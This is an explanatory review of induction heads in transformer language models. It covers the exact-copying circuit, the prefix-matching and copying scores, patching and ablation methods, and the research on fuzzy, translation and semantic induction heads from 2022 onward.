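# Fuzzy, semantic and concept-level induction heads in large language models

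## How an attention head copies a repeated token

An induction head is a component of a large language model that continues a repeated pattern. When a piece of text appears a second time, the head attends to what followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to produce that again. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found such heads in very small models and worked out how they operate (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021).

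Exact repetition is simpler than other things language models do, such as translating words, completing patterns with similar items and paraphrasing sentences. Researchers disagree about which components do these other tasks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the same kind of head handles both exact and approximate repetition. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reported separate heads that copy whole words. Both positions build on the mechanism for exact copying and on a few standard measurements.

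### Tokens and the running state

Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. A common word is usually one token, but a rarer one may take several. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "waxwing", a bird name that splits into w|ax|wing. The split can also depend on spacing. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, "Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it, but at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space, it becomes "R" and "alph". To write "waxwing", a model has to predict three tokens in a row, and nothing in its input marks them as one word.

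For every token in the text, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as a stored entry for that token, called its embedding. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. MLP layers work on each position separately, while attention layers have several parallel heads that move information from one position to another. At the end, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers it to be the next token.

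The vector has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a head typically works with only 64 or 128 of them. One position can therefore hold several facts without interference, such as its own token and the one before it, and exact copying depends on this ability.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. The matching circuit of a head, usually abbreviated QK for "query-key", sets how much attention position $i$ pays to each position $j$ up to and including itself:

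$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j\right)$$

The current position supplies the query and the other position supplies the key. The matrix $W_{QK}$, fixed in training, determines which features of one go with which features of the other, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. (Working models also divide the scores by a constant, which changes nothing here.) The output circuit, OV for "output-value", then sets what the head adds to the current position:

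$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The two matrices are separate, so where a head attends does not determine what it writes. A head could attend to one word and promote a different one. Elhage and colleagues point to a kind of mistake that follows from this separation. If a single head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at", because what it writes depends on "keep" and not on the preposition it is writing to.

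### Exact induction, step by step

If a text contains "waxwing" and "w" appears again later, "ax" is a good guess for the next token. This pattern is usually written [A][B] … [A], and the head should make [B] more likely as the next token.

A head in the first layer cannot do this because its score compares the vector at the second "w" with the vector at "ax", which does not yet contain any information about the token before it. Heads in one-layer models copy more crudely, by attending to earlier tokens that commonly follow the current one and raising their predicted probability.

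With a second layer the missing fact can be put in place beforehand. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends, at every position, to the position just before, and writes the identity of that neighbour into the current vector. The vector at "ax" now carries a mark that amounts to "preceded by w", in dimensions of its own. When the model reaches the second "w", the induction head in a later layer forms its query from the current token and compares it with these marks. If $e_w$ is the embedding of "w", the part of the attention score that matters is

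$$e_w^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_w$$

where $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ is the output matrix of the previous-token head. Training has shaped the product of the two matrices so that this number is large when the same token stands on both sides and small otherwise. Attention therefore lands on "ax", one place to the right of the old "w", and the output circuit raises the logit of the token it finds there.

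If the text does continue with "ax", the procedure repeats. The query is now "ax", the mark "preceded by ax" is at "wing", and the head promotes "wing". The circuit has copied the whole word one token at a time, without needing to represent a bird. The simplest induction heads match on one preceding token, as here, though Olsson and colleagues often saw heads that match on several. Attention weights sum to one, so a head must attend somewhere even when nothing matches. In the small models of Elhage and colleagues, it attends to a special token at the start of the text, where the attention has almost no effect. Because a large attention weight can have so little effect, Feucht and colleagues, among others, multiply each weight by the size of the vector that the head would move.

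Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, break the circuit into five computations: attending one step back, copying the neighbour's identity, reading the right parts of the vector, matching, and copying to the output. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, provide good evidence that these suffice. They studied a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters. When they disabled its two previous-token heads, one induction head's attention to the correct token fell from 0.70 to 0.01. They then wrote the circuit by hand into an untrained model, using weights that match tokens by identity and contain nothing about meaning. Before any training, the four handwritten induction heads placed between 0.74 and 0.81 of their attention on the correct token. They note that such a circuit accounts for exact short repeats but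 not for fuzzy ones.

### Scoring heads on random tokens

Weights are much harder to interpret directly in large models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. To qualify, a head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

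The prefix-matching score measures how much a head attends to the token just after the earlier occurrence of the current token. An experimenter draws $T$ random tokens, writes the sequence out twice and averages the attention from each position $i$ in the second copy to position $i - T + 1$. Fittschen and colleagues used sequences of 128 tokens, for which evenly spread attention would give a score of about 0.008, and counted a head as an induction head if it scored above 0.3.

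The copying score measures how strongly a head's output favors the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues feed the model 25 random tokens, convert the head's output directly into logits, and keep only the logits that the head raises above the average. They then compute what share of the increase across the sample's tokens goes to the attended token, and rescale the result to run from −1 to 1.

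A head can pass one test and fail the other. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a study that traces induction heads back to the training examples that promote them, found that a probe of attention alone picked out those examples less well than a probe that included the output. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applied both tests, with a somewhat different copying score, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It required a head to exceed the 95th percentile on each test, and seven of the model's 1,024 heads did. Researchers have not agreed on a cut-off. One group uses a fixed value and another a percentile, so different papers may identify different sets of induction heads in the same model.

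The test uses random tokens so that a head can predict the next token only from repetition. In ordinary text, a head might make "Obama" more likely after "Barack" because the two go together in the training data, whether or not the pair appeared earlier in the text. In a random string, no token makes any other more plausible. Feucht and colleagues shuffle tokens from real documents, because some vocabulary entries occur so rarely in training that models may treat them oddly. The test cannot detect copying that depends on meaning, because a random string contains no words to translate and few whole words to copy. A low score therefore shows only that a head does not do exact induction.

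### Patching and ablation

Attention patterns and logits describe what a head does, but a model may not depend on it. To find out, researchers intervene.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run of the model with its activation from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves a component's activation, then runs it on the second, replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If this raises the logit of "Paris" relative to that of "Rome", the component carries information about the landmark.

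Patching activity from a run that works into a run that fails tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If a task needs two heads together, restoring only one of them does not bring the behaviour back, even though both are necessary. If either head is enough, the behaviour continues when one is broken.

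Patching finds only the components that handle what differs between the two prompts. Both landmark prompts are in English and ask for a location, so patching between them will not find the components that handle English or locations. Patching between the Colosseum prompt and an Italian version of it would find the components that handle language, but not those that handle the landmark. The choice of metric also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability, and they trust the difference between two logits most.

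Ablation is a blunter method, in which the experimenter removes a component's contribution and observes what the model can no longer do. The obvious way is to set the component's output to zero, but the rest of the model may never receive that value in normal use. Mean ablation instead fixes the output at its average over many texts, which removes whatever was specific to the present text and keeps the constant part.

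An experiment by Fittschen and colleagues shows that zeroing a layer's output and replacing it with its average can lead to different conclusions. When they set the output of the first MLP layer to zero, the score of a previous-token head dropped from 0.99 to 0.03 and that of an induction head from 0.70 to 0.03. When they fixed the output at its average, the scores were 1.00 and 0.80. The heads therefore needed a constant signal from the layer, the same at every position, rather than information about which token is which. The model's loss on copying (its prediction error) rose from 6.2 to 11.5 with zeros but only to 7.8 with the average, so the token-specific part of the output does contribute to copying, though far less than the zeroing result suggested.

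Even mean ablation can understate a component's importance, because other components may compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backups replaced about 70 per cent of the missing effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes that such components are backups that switch on. In its experiments, most of them already counteracted the signal in the intact model, and removing the signal only reduced that counteraction. Under either explanation, performance drops by less than the component contributed. Ablation can also overstate a head's importance to a single function, since a head may have several and ablation removes all the text-specific ones at once. If a model translates worse without a certain head, the drop alone does not show whether the head supplied the word, the language or the instruction to translate.

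### In-context learning in two senses

Researchers care about induction heads largely because of in-context learning, in which a model improves by using the text in its context, with no change to its weights. The term "in-context learning" has two meanings, and results for one may not hold for the other.

In the first, prediction improves as the text goes on. Olsson and colleagues measure this as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, so a more negative number means more learning. (Yin and Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.) Exact induction helps here because names and phrases recur in most documents. In the small models that Olsson and colleagues studied, however, removing most heads other than induction heads appeared to increase in-context learning by this measure. They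 suggest that the removal made ordinary prediction worse, which left more room for the context to improve it.

The second meaning is solving a task from examples. For instance, the prompt might show a few English words with their French translations and end with a new English word. Yin and Steinhardt measure accuracy on 19 such tasks, with 100 prompts for each. It is less obvious how exact induction could help with these tasks, because the correct answer often does not appear in the prompt.

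### A copy with no repeated token

Feucht and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a model that has read *pommes de terre*, the French for "potatoes", and must now write the English. In their example, the French takes four tokens, beginning p|ommes, and the English takes two, pot|atoes.

Exact induction fails at every stage. When the model is about to write "pot", that token has not appeared earlier in the text. The matching circuit might still attend to the French phrase, for instance because the same punctuation mark precedes both, but the output circuit would then promote "p", the first token of *pommes*. After the model writes "pot", the head has no earlier "pot" to match, so it has no basis for predicting "atoes". Advancing through the French phrase one token at a time would not help either, because "atoes" does not correspond to any single token in *pommes de terre*. To translate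 the word, a head must at least output something other than the token it attends to.

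## 2022: the proposal that the same heads copy similar words

In March 2022 Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that the heads that copy exact tokens also do looser kinds of copying, including translation. On their account, a head that completes [A][B] … [A] with [B] can also complete [A*][B*] … [A] with [B], where A* and B* are different tokens that resemble A and B. If A* and B* are French words and A and B are their English equivalents, such a head could translate a sentence word by word. It would find the French equivalent of the English word just written, move to the next French word, and make the English translation of that word a more likely output.

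Olsson and colleagues describe this as a nearest-neighbor search over the context. A nearest-neighbor method predicts the outcome of a new case by reusing the outcome of the most similar recorded case. Here the recorded cases come from the text so far, and induction is exact when the closest neighbor is identical. Olsson and colleagues also proposed a broader hypothesis, that circuits of this kind carry out most in-context learning in large models. They defined in-context learning as the fall in prediction error as a text goes on. They called their evidence for the hypothesis "preliminary and indirect".

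### The link between induction heads and in-context learning

Much of that evidence came from 34 models of one to 40 layers, which Olsson and colleagues analyzed at many points in training. In the models with at least two layers, in-context learning rose abruptly early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token grew from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form these heads, never developed much in-context learning.

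Two changes can coincide without one causing the other, so they also altered the architecture. The altered heads could match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer, because each position's key was a mixture of its own key and its neighbor's:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner than usual. Both results are what one would expect if induction heads were responsible.

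The strongest evidence comes from ablations, which were run only on small models. In models of up to six layers without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, the same experiment gave only suggestive evidence. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the full-scale models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters, because the compute needed to remove every head in turn grows faster than model size. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium" and correlational. Large models also have room for other heads that combine information across layers, and they noted that if these form in the same window of training, they could account for more of the improvement than induction heads do.

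Their in-context learning score is also a coarse measure for this purpose. After the early jump, it is about the same for a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model. Olsson and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the same mechanism is at work in small and large models. But because the score barely differs between these two models, it cannot show what else the larger one does with its context. Even a complete explanation of the score might leave out translation. To connect exact copying with more abstract tasks, they needed examples of heads that do both.

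### Three heads in a 40-layer model

The paper gives three such examples, all from the 13-billion-parameter model. The scores below come from the random-token tests, where copying scores can range from −1 to 1.

| Head | Layer, out of 40 | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

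Olsson and colleagues place the pattern-matching head in layer 8 in their table of scores but in layer 26 in the text that describes the head. They do not explain the difference, and one of the two numbers is presumably a mistake.

The literal copying head, which performs exact induction, serves as a baseline. The test text was the opening of a Harry Potter novel, with its first few sentences repeated at the end. The head predicted recurring names such as "Dursley", then the phrase "a small son" when it came up again, and finally the repeated sentences in full. Each time, it attended to the earlier occurrence.

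The text for the translation head was one sentence about a temple in English, then French, then German. When a head copies a repeated passage exactly, its attention moves forward one position for every token it reads, so a plot of its attention shows a straight diagonal line. The translation head's diagonal wandered, which Olsson and colleagues attributed to differences in word order and in the number of tokens per word. The English sentence ends "that I've ever seen", while the German ends "den ich je gesehen habe", with the equivalent of "have" last. A head following the English while the model writes the German has to go forward to "seen" and then back to "'ve".

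The head did not always raise the logit of the correct translation, even when it attended to the matching word in another language. Over the whole text, though, its contributions did favor the right words. Olsson and colleagues measured this by converting the head's output directly into logits, ignoring any processing by later layers. They guess that later layers have to process the output before it becomes a prediction. They do not address the problem of differing token counts that Feucht and colleagues later raised.

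The translation head's copying score of 0.20 deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. Olsson and colleagues say that all their example heads score highly on both tests, but this is by far the lowest copying score of the three. There is reason to expect a low score, because a head does well on the copying test by promoting the token it attends to. A head that translates should attend to "temple" and promote "Tempel", so a perfect translator would fail. "Translation head" in the 2022 sense therefore means a head that matches prefixes well on random tokens, copies them at least weakly, and also follows a sentence from one language into another.

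The pattern-matching head faced an artificial task. Each line of the text held two words and a label, and the label depended on the categories of the words:

- a month and an animal: 0
- a month and a fruit: 1
- a color and an animal: 2
- a color and a fruit: 3

The lines came in random order, with entries such as "blue pear: 3" and "April frog: 0". At each colon the model had to predict the label, and a head could help by attending to the label of an earlier line of the same type. Exact induction on a single token doesn't help, because a colon comes before every label and so all earlier labels match equally well. With four equally common types, a head doing this would put about a quarter of its attention on correct labels. On a range of similar problems, the pattern-matching head put about 65% there. It could often ignore a misleading repeated word. From "January bird" it attended mainly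 to "April fish", which shares both categories, rather than to "grey bird", which repeats the word "bird".

This is good evidence that the head matches on something more general than token identity, though some of the 65% may still come from repeated words. In the published example "March fish" occurs twice, and Olsson and colleagues do not report how well the head does when both words are new. The task also tests only the approximate matching in their proposal. The copying is literal, because the label the head needs to promote is the same token as the label it attends to. Of the three examples, only the translation head has to promote something other than what it attends to, and it is also the only one whose direct effect on the output was imprecise.

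### Why one head might do both

Olsson and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that these heads run a general algorithm of which exact copying is a special case. Translating English into English, for example, is copying, so a head that finds equivalents would reproduce a repeated passage word for word. The other is that the head's behavior depends on its input. It copies literally when its input vectors hold little beyond the tokens themselves, but earlier layers may give an English word and its French equivalent similar vectors, in which case the same operation matches by meaning.

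The explanations are compatible, but the one about inputs is easier to test. If it is right, disrupting the earlier layers' contribution should damage translation and leave exact copying mostly intact. Olsson and colleagues did not run this experiment. Under this explanation, a head's position also matters. For a translation head in layer 7, only a handful of earlier layers can bring the vectors of three languages together. The pattern-matching head may draw on a few earlier layers or on more than half the model, depending on which account of its layer is correct.

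As for mechanism, they say that fully reverse-engineering such heads was beyond them, because the heads sit in large models with MLP layers. They guess that two things change from the small-model circuit. The matching circuit compares more than the one preceding token, and both circuits work on abstract linguistic features in place of exact tokens. If earlier layers have turned each word into a vector of features $\phi$, the matching score for exact induction becomes

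$$\phi(A)^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, \phi(A^*)$$

which can be large whenever A and A* have the relevant features in common. Nothing else about the matching needs to change. The previous-token head must, however, now carry the features along with the token's identity, or the later head will have nothing abstract to compare.

### An illustration of soft matching

A small calculation shows how one rule can produce both kinds of behavior. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any model. Suppose a text has said that the sofa creaked, the couch sagged and the lamp flickered, and that it now mentions the sofa again. Let the similarity of "sofa" be 1 to itself, 0.8 to "couch" and 0 to "lamp". The head turns the similarities $s_j$ into attention weights with a softmax:

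$$a_j = \frac{e^{\beta s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta s_k}}$$

The sharpness $\beta$ sets how strongly the head magnifies differences in similarity. The head puts each weight on the word after the match, as in exact induction.

| Word the head attends to | Similarity of the word before it | Weight at sharpness 2 | Weight at sharpness 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| creaked | 1 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| sagged | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
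| flickered | 0 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

At sharpness 2, the head spreads its attention across neighbors, giving more than a third to "sagged". At sharpness 10, it behaves much more like an exact copier. Deleting the sentence about the sofa raises the share for "sagged" to 83% at sharpness 2 and more than 99% at sharpness 10. The head then completes a similar phrase instead of copying a repeated one, with no change in its weights.

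Real contexts are longer, which favors sharp heads. With 500 unrelated words and no exact match, the couch's continuation would get about 1% of the attention at sharpness 2 and about 86% at sharpness 10. A head that can pick out a near match from a long text will therefore tend to prefer an exact match when there is one.

On repeated random tokens, a soft matcher like this would be hard to distinguish from a head that matches only identical tokens. Both would score well, because the exact match is always present and similar tokens are rare. The calculation also covers only the matching circuit. The head still promotes "sagged" itself. To translate, its output circuit would have to turn the word it finds into a different one.

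### How much three examples can support

Olsson and colleagues call these examples anecdotal and say they support only the "plausibility" of the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in large models. This seems right, because they chose the heads by hand. They report finding many induction heads that translate, but they show only one, on one sentence, and do not count how many of the model's induction heads do anything similar. That sentence is also a little easier than it could be, because "temple" is spelled the same in English and French.

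A more serious gap is that the paper did not ablate the translation head. The head's attention follows the sentence and its output favors the right words, but the model might translate just as well without it, since other heads could contribute most of the translation and this one only a little. Mean-ablating it on a set of translation prompts would have tested this fairly directly, at least if no backup heads compensate for its removal.

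The examples are also limited because the search was only for heads that pass the random-token test and do something more abstract. They can show that the two abilities sometimes occur in one head, but not that the heads most important for translation are induction heads, because the search would have missed any head that translates well but fails on random tokens. Later experiments that looked for heads in other ways reported separate routes for exact and meaning-based copying.

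The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning has also narrowed. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* used the term to mean solving tasks from a few examples. It found that removing function vector heads, whose output represents the task shown in the examples, reduces accuracy more than removing induction heads. This result doesn't contradict the 2022 measurements, which used the other sense of the term, but it is evidence against using them to explain few-shot tasks.

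### Whether the small-model mechanism carries over

Another objection concerns the definition of an induction head. *Behavioral and mechanistic definitions often confuse AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, distinguishes two uses of the term. In the mechanistic use, an induction head is part of a particular circuit, such as the one researchers found in two-layer models, where it works with a previous-token head. In the behavioral use, it is any head that scores well on repeated random tokens. The post argues that people confuse the two and so believe that the inner workings of large models are much better understood than they are. It acknowledges that Olsson and colleagues say clearly that their own definition is behavioral.

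The distinction matters because someone who knows how a head works can estimate what it will do on unfamiliar text and what will break without it, which a high score on random tokens doesn't allow. Of the three example heads, the translation head has a higher prefix-matching score than the literal copying head, but that score gives no reason to expect it to match a sentence with its German translation. Olsson and colleagues could only discover this behavior by giving the head a sentence in three languages.

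A different circuit can produce the same behavior. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of induction heads that work by position. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that occurrence's position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. If such a circuit did fuzzy matching, the earlier head would have to compare the tokens for similarity, so the guess about richer features in the induction head's own matching circuit would not apply.

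The textbook circuit explains only part of what induction heads do, even in a two-layer model. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tested the circuit by replacing everything it supposedly ignores with information from an unrelated text. If the description were complete, the model would predict as well as before. On tokens where induction tends to help, the intact model had a loss of 0.160, and feeding its induction heads unrelated text raised this to 0.213. Giving the heads only what the textbook circuit uses recovered 35% of the difference. Most of the shortfall came from the matching. Restricting what the heads copy to the attended token's own embedding recovered 90%, but restricting the query to the current token's embedding recovered 51%.

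This result counts against the simple circuit, but not necessarily against fuzzy matching. The Redwood researchers recovered between 86% and 91% when they let the matching use the last three tokens and the contributions of other first-layer heads. One of those heads attended from "GOP" to earlier mentions of "Democratic" and "Party", which they tentatively connect with soft induction. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood also reported that the output circuit of an induction head in a two-layer model did some fuzzy matching between tokens of similar meaning. Some fuzzy matching therefore occurs even in models with no MLP layers to build abstract features.

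Four years later, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) examined part of the mechanistic guess in a large model, Claude Haiku 3.5. In *HeadVis*, they broke the attention scores and outputs of heads down into interpretable features. They found fuzzy induction heads that match words across languages, antonyms, and kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". The head they traced in detail matches rhymes. When a line of verse ended in "gleam", this head attended from that word to the line break after "dream", because a feature for the vowel sound of the current word matched a feature for a line break following a similar sound. Its output circuit then promoted another line break.

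For this head, the guess about matching was correct. The head makes the same kind of comparison as in exact induction, but matches sounds instead of tokens. The guess about copying was not needed, because the output was a literal copy, as were the labels in the 2022 pattern test. Luger and colleagues also confirm the worry about scores, finding that their induction score, which measures attention to exact repeats in ordinary text, does not track fuzzy induction.

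## 2024: heads that raise a related word

Heads that match rhymes or word categories still copy words literally, which is not enough for translation. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) reported heads that attend to one word and raise the logit of another word related to it by grammar or meaning. In their example, the head attends to "pen" and raises the logit of "writing". They named these semantic induction heads and inferred that such heads play a crucial role in in-context learning.

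### How they differ from exact induction

In exact induction, the current token determines where the head attends, and the head promotes the token it attends to. If a text contains "a nice pen" and then another "a", the head attends to "nice" and promotes "nice" as the next token.

The definition of a semantic induction head drops both conditions. The current token can be anything, as long as it comes after both words of the related pair. For example, the head can attend to "pen" for any reason and promote "writing", or perhaps "nice", which modifies "pen". The head doesn't have to match the current token with anything earlier, so nothing corresponds to the second [A] in the pattern [A][B] … [A]. The definition is almost entirely about the output circuit.

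### The relation index

Ren and colleagues score each head with a relation index, which measures how strongly the head favors the second word of a related pair when it attends to the first. (They call the two words the head token and the tail token. The terms come from knowledge graphs and have nothing to do with attention heads.)

The calculation begins with a filter. Let $s$ be the position of the first word and $j$ the current position. The head counts at $j$ only if it attends to $s$ much more than to any other position:

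$$\frac{A_{js}}{\max_{k \neq s} A_{jk}} > 2.2$$

They chose 2.2 because larger ratios are rare, and cut-offs of 2.0 and 2.5 gave a similar set of heads. Next, they convert the head's output $h_j$ into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, using the matrix $W_U$ with which the model itself produces logits:

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U h_j)$$

From here on, only tokens that have already appeared in the text matter. The index subtracts their mean probability $\bar{p}$ from each and sets negative results to zero, which leaves the tokens that the head favors over the rest of the text. The score is the related word's share of what remains:

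$$q_t = \max(0,\; p_t - \bar{p}), \qquad a = \frac{q_{\text{related}}}{\sum_t q_t}$$

The head's relation index is the average of $a$ over positions and pairs. Apart from the filter, it is close to the copying score in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022). The copying score's numerator uses the attended token instead of the related one.

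The numbers in this example are invented. A text contains five different tokens, and the pair is "pen" and "writing".

| Token | Attention | Probability | Amount above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| pen | 0.55 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| writing | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| desk | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0 |
| lamp | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0 |
| bought | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0 |

The head passes the filter, since 0.55 is 2.75 times 0.20. Subtracting the mean probability of 0.015 leaves 0.035, of which "writing" has 0.025, so the score is 0.71. The copying score at the same position would be the share for "pen", 0.29.

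A high score can mislead. In the example, the five probabilities add up to only 0.075, and the index leaves out the rest. The head could promote "ink", which is not in the text, ten times as strongly as "writing" and still score 0.71. For the same reason, the index cannot detect a head that translates a word into one that the text does not yet contain. The head in the example also puts 20% of its attention on "writing" itself, so part of the boost could be plain copying. The filter allows this as long as the second-largest weight is below about 45% of the largest.

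This reading assumes that $h_j$ is the head's actual output, as in Bansal and colleagues' score. Ren and colleagues' formula instead applies the output circuit to the vector at the current position, which would measure what the head writes when it attends to that position rather than to "pen". This is probably loose notation, because they describe a head that attends to the first word.

### Grammatical relations

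The main experiments used InternLM2-1.8B, an open model with 24 layers of 16 heads each. The texts came from AGENDA, a dataset that pairs abstracts of scientific papers with graphs of the relations between the entities they mention. Its test set has 1,000 samples. To find grammatical relations, Ren and colleagues parsed the sentences and kept three types: subject and verb, verb and object, and modifier and modified word.

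The strongest heads had an index near 0.3 for subjects and objects, and somewhat lower for modifiers. About ten heads stood out for objects, while high scores for subjects were spread over more heads. As a baseline, Ren and colleagues replaced the related word in every pair with the tenth token of the text, and no head then reached 0.1.

The gap between 0.3 and 0.1 suggests that something about the related word makes the heads promote it, but the tenth token is a weak control. Subjects and objects tend to be close to their verbs, whereas the tenth token could be any distance away. A head that promotes whatever is near the word it attends to would beat this baseline without being sensitive to grammar. A fairer comparison would use an unrelated word at the same distance.

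### Relations between entities

AGENDA labels seven relations between entities: part-of, compare, used-for, feature-of, hyponym-of (a kind of), evaluate-for and conjunction. Many entities are several tokens long, which the index can't handle, so Ren and colleagues replaced each entity with a capital letter. They avoided six letters, such as "A" and "I", that often appear alone and have their own meaning. They also removed the most frequent function words. A sentence such as "A pen is a tool for writing" might become "P tool R".

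Between 5 and 15 heads represented each relation. The used-for, hyponym-of and conjunction relations were more concentrated in particular heads than the other relations were. Some heads also scored well with the pair reversed, promoting "P" while attending to "R". Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands the relation in both directions.

The advantage of substituting letters for words is that the head must be using information from the text, since nothing in training would teach a model that R is what P is for. But the substitution also removes the words' meaning. The paper's example, in which "pen" leads to "writing", is a used-for relation, and for those relations the model saw only letters. The experiment therefore does not test whether a head moves from one meaning to a related one.

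Removing function words makes the result harder to interpret, because words like "for", "of" and "and" often express the relation. Two entities joined by "and" may end up as neighboring letters. A head that promotes neighbors would then score well on conjunction in both directions.

### Whether each relation has its own heads

Ren and colleagues also looked for the highest-scoring head on each individual pair. Again, around 5 to 15 heads came up frequently for each relation. Some came up for several relations, such as head 4 in layer 2, which recurred across the grammatical ones. The researchers conclude that the mapping between heads and human-defined relations is many-to-many.

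A later experiment on a different behavior supports caution about assigning heads to relations. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied how an earlier answer interferes with a later one in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", the model becomes more likely to give Tokyo as the capital of China. They searched for heads whose removal reduces this effect, first for each of 19 relations separately and then for a mixture of them. On a scale where 1 means undoing the whole effect, removing 80 heads found on the mixture scored 1.46 on average, compared with 1.40 for 80 heads found on the relation being tested. Removing heads that the separate searches rarely found scored 0.08.

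A set of heads worked best on the relation used to find it, but most heads found by searching on a single relation also matter for many others. This may also be true of the heads that score highest on the relation index, though Zheng and Shi did not measure it.

### Three levels of in-context learning

Ren and colleagues also trained a second model from scratch, with 20 layers of 16 heads each, and saved a copy every 200 steps. Each step covered about 4 million tokens. They divided in-context learning into three levels and recorded when each appeared during training.

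| Level | What the model must do | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Loss reduction | Predict later tokens better than early ones | From the start of training |
| Format compliance | Answer in the form the examples use, even if wrongly | From 400 steps (1.6 billion tokens) |
| Pattern discovery | Give the right answer | From 1,000 to 2,000 steps (4 to 8 billion tokens) |

Loss reduction is in-context learning in the 2022 sense, and the other two levels concern learning from examples. In the simplest test, the model saw lines such as "apple, January: 0" and "April, orange: 1", where the order of the categories determined the label. Any number counted as the right format, but only the correct number counted as pattern discovery. Harder versions had four or nine labels. In another set of tasks, the model answered "true" or "false" to whether two words had a given relation, such as part and whole.

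At 400 training steps, giving the model more examples began to improve its format accuracy with two labels. The same happened at 600 steps with four labels and at 800 steps with nine. By 1,000 steps, the model used the right format almost every time when given 20 examples. It predicted the correct labels with considerable accuracy later, at around 1,400 steps, or nearly 6 billion tokens. Ren and colleagues' figure of 4 billion tokens for pattern discovery therefore marks its earliest signs.

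The order is less clear for the true-or-false tasks, where the right format and the correct answers both began to emerge at about 2,000 steps. Even at 15,000 steps, the model used the right format only 50% to 70% of the time, so some of its apparent failures to find the pattern were cases where it did not answer "true" or "false" at all.

### What the timing can support

Ren and colleagues then tracked the relation index over the same training run. The index began to rise at the start of training in some heads, alongside loss reduction, and after 1,000 or 2,000 steps in others, alongside pattern discovery. They infer from this that semantic induction heads help to produce in-context learning.

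The inference is weak, partly because of how they drew the curves. They plotted only a sample of heads whose index increased, so the plots do not show how many heads stayed flat or declined. They also dropped the 2.2 filter and required only that the first word receive the most attention, because hardly any heads attend so sharply early in training. A head can pass this looser test while spreading its attention over several words, which makes ordinary copying harder to rule out. Some heads also rise early and others late, so their timing can match more than one level of in-context learning.

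Many abilities also improve in the first few billion tokens of training, whether or not one depends on another. The 2022 argument about exact induction heads relied on a similar coincidence in timing. That argument became less persuasive when Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) discouraged copying during training and found that models still learned tasks whose answers are not in the prompt (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*).

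It is also unclear how a head that promotes related words would help with most of these tasks. As in the 2022 pattern test, the model can copy the label from an earlier line of the same type, and promoting a word related to "apple" would not produce a "0". Such a head might be more useful for judging whether two words name a part and its whole, but Ren and colleagues did not ablate or patch the heads to test this. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated heads on similar word-category tasks, but they selected them by prefix matching, so their results concern a different set of heads.

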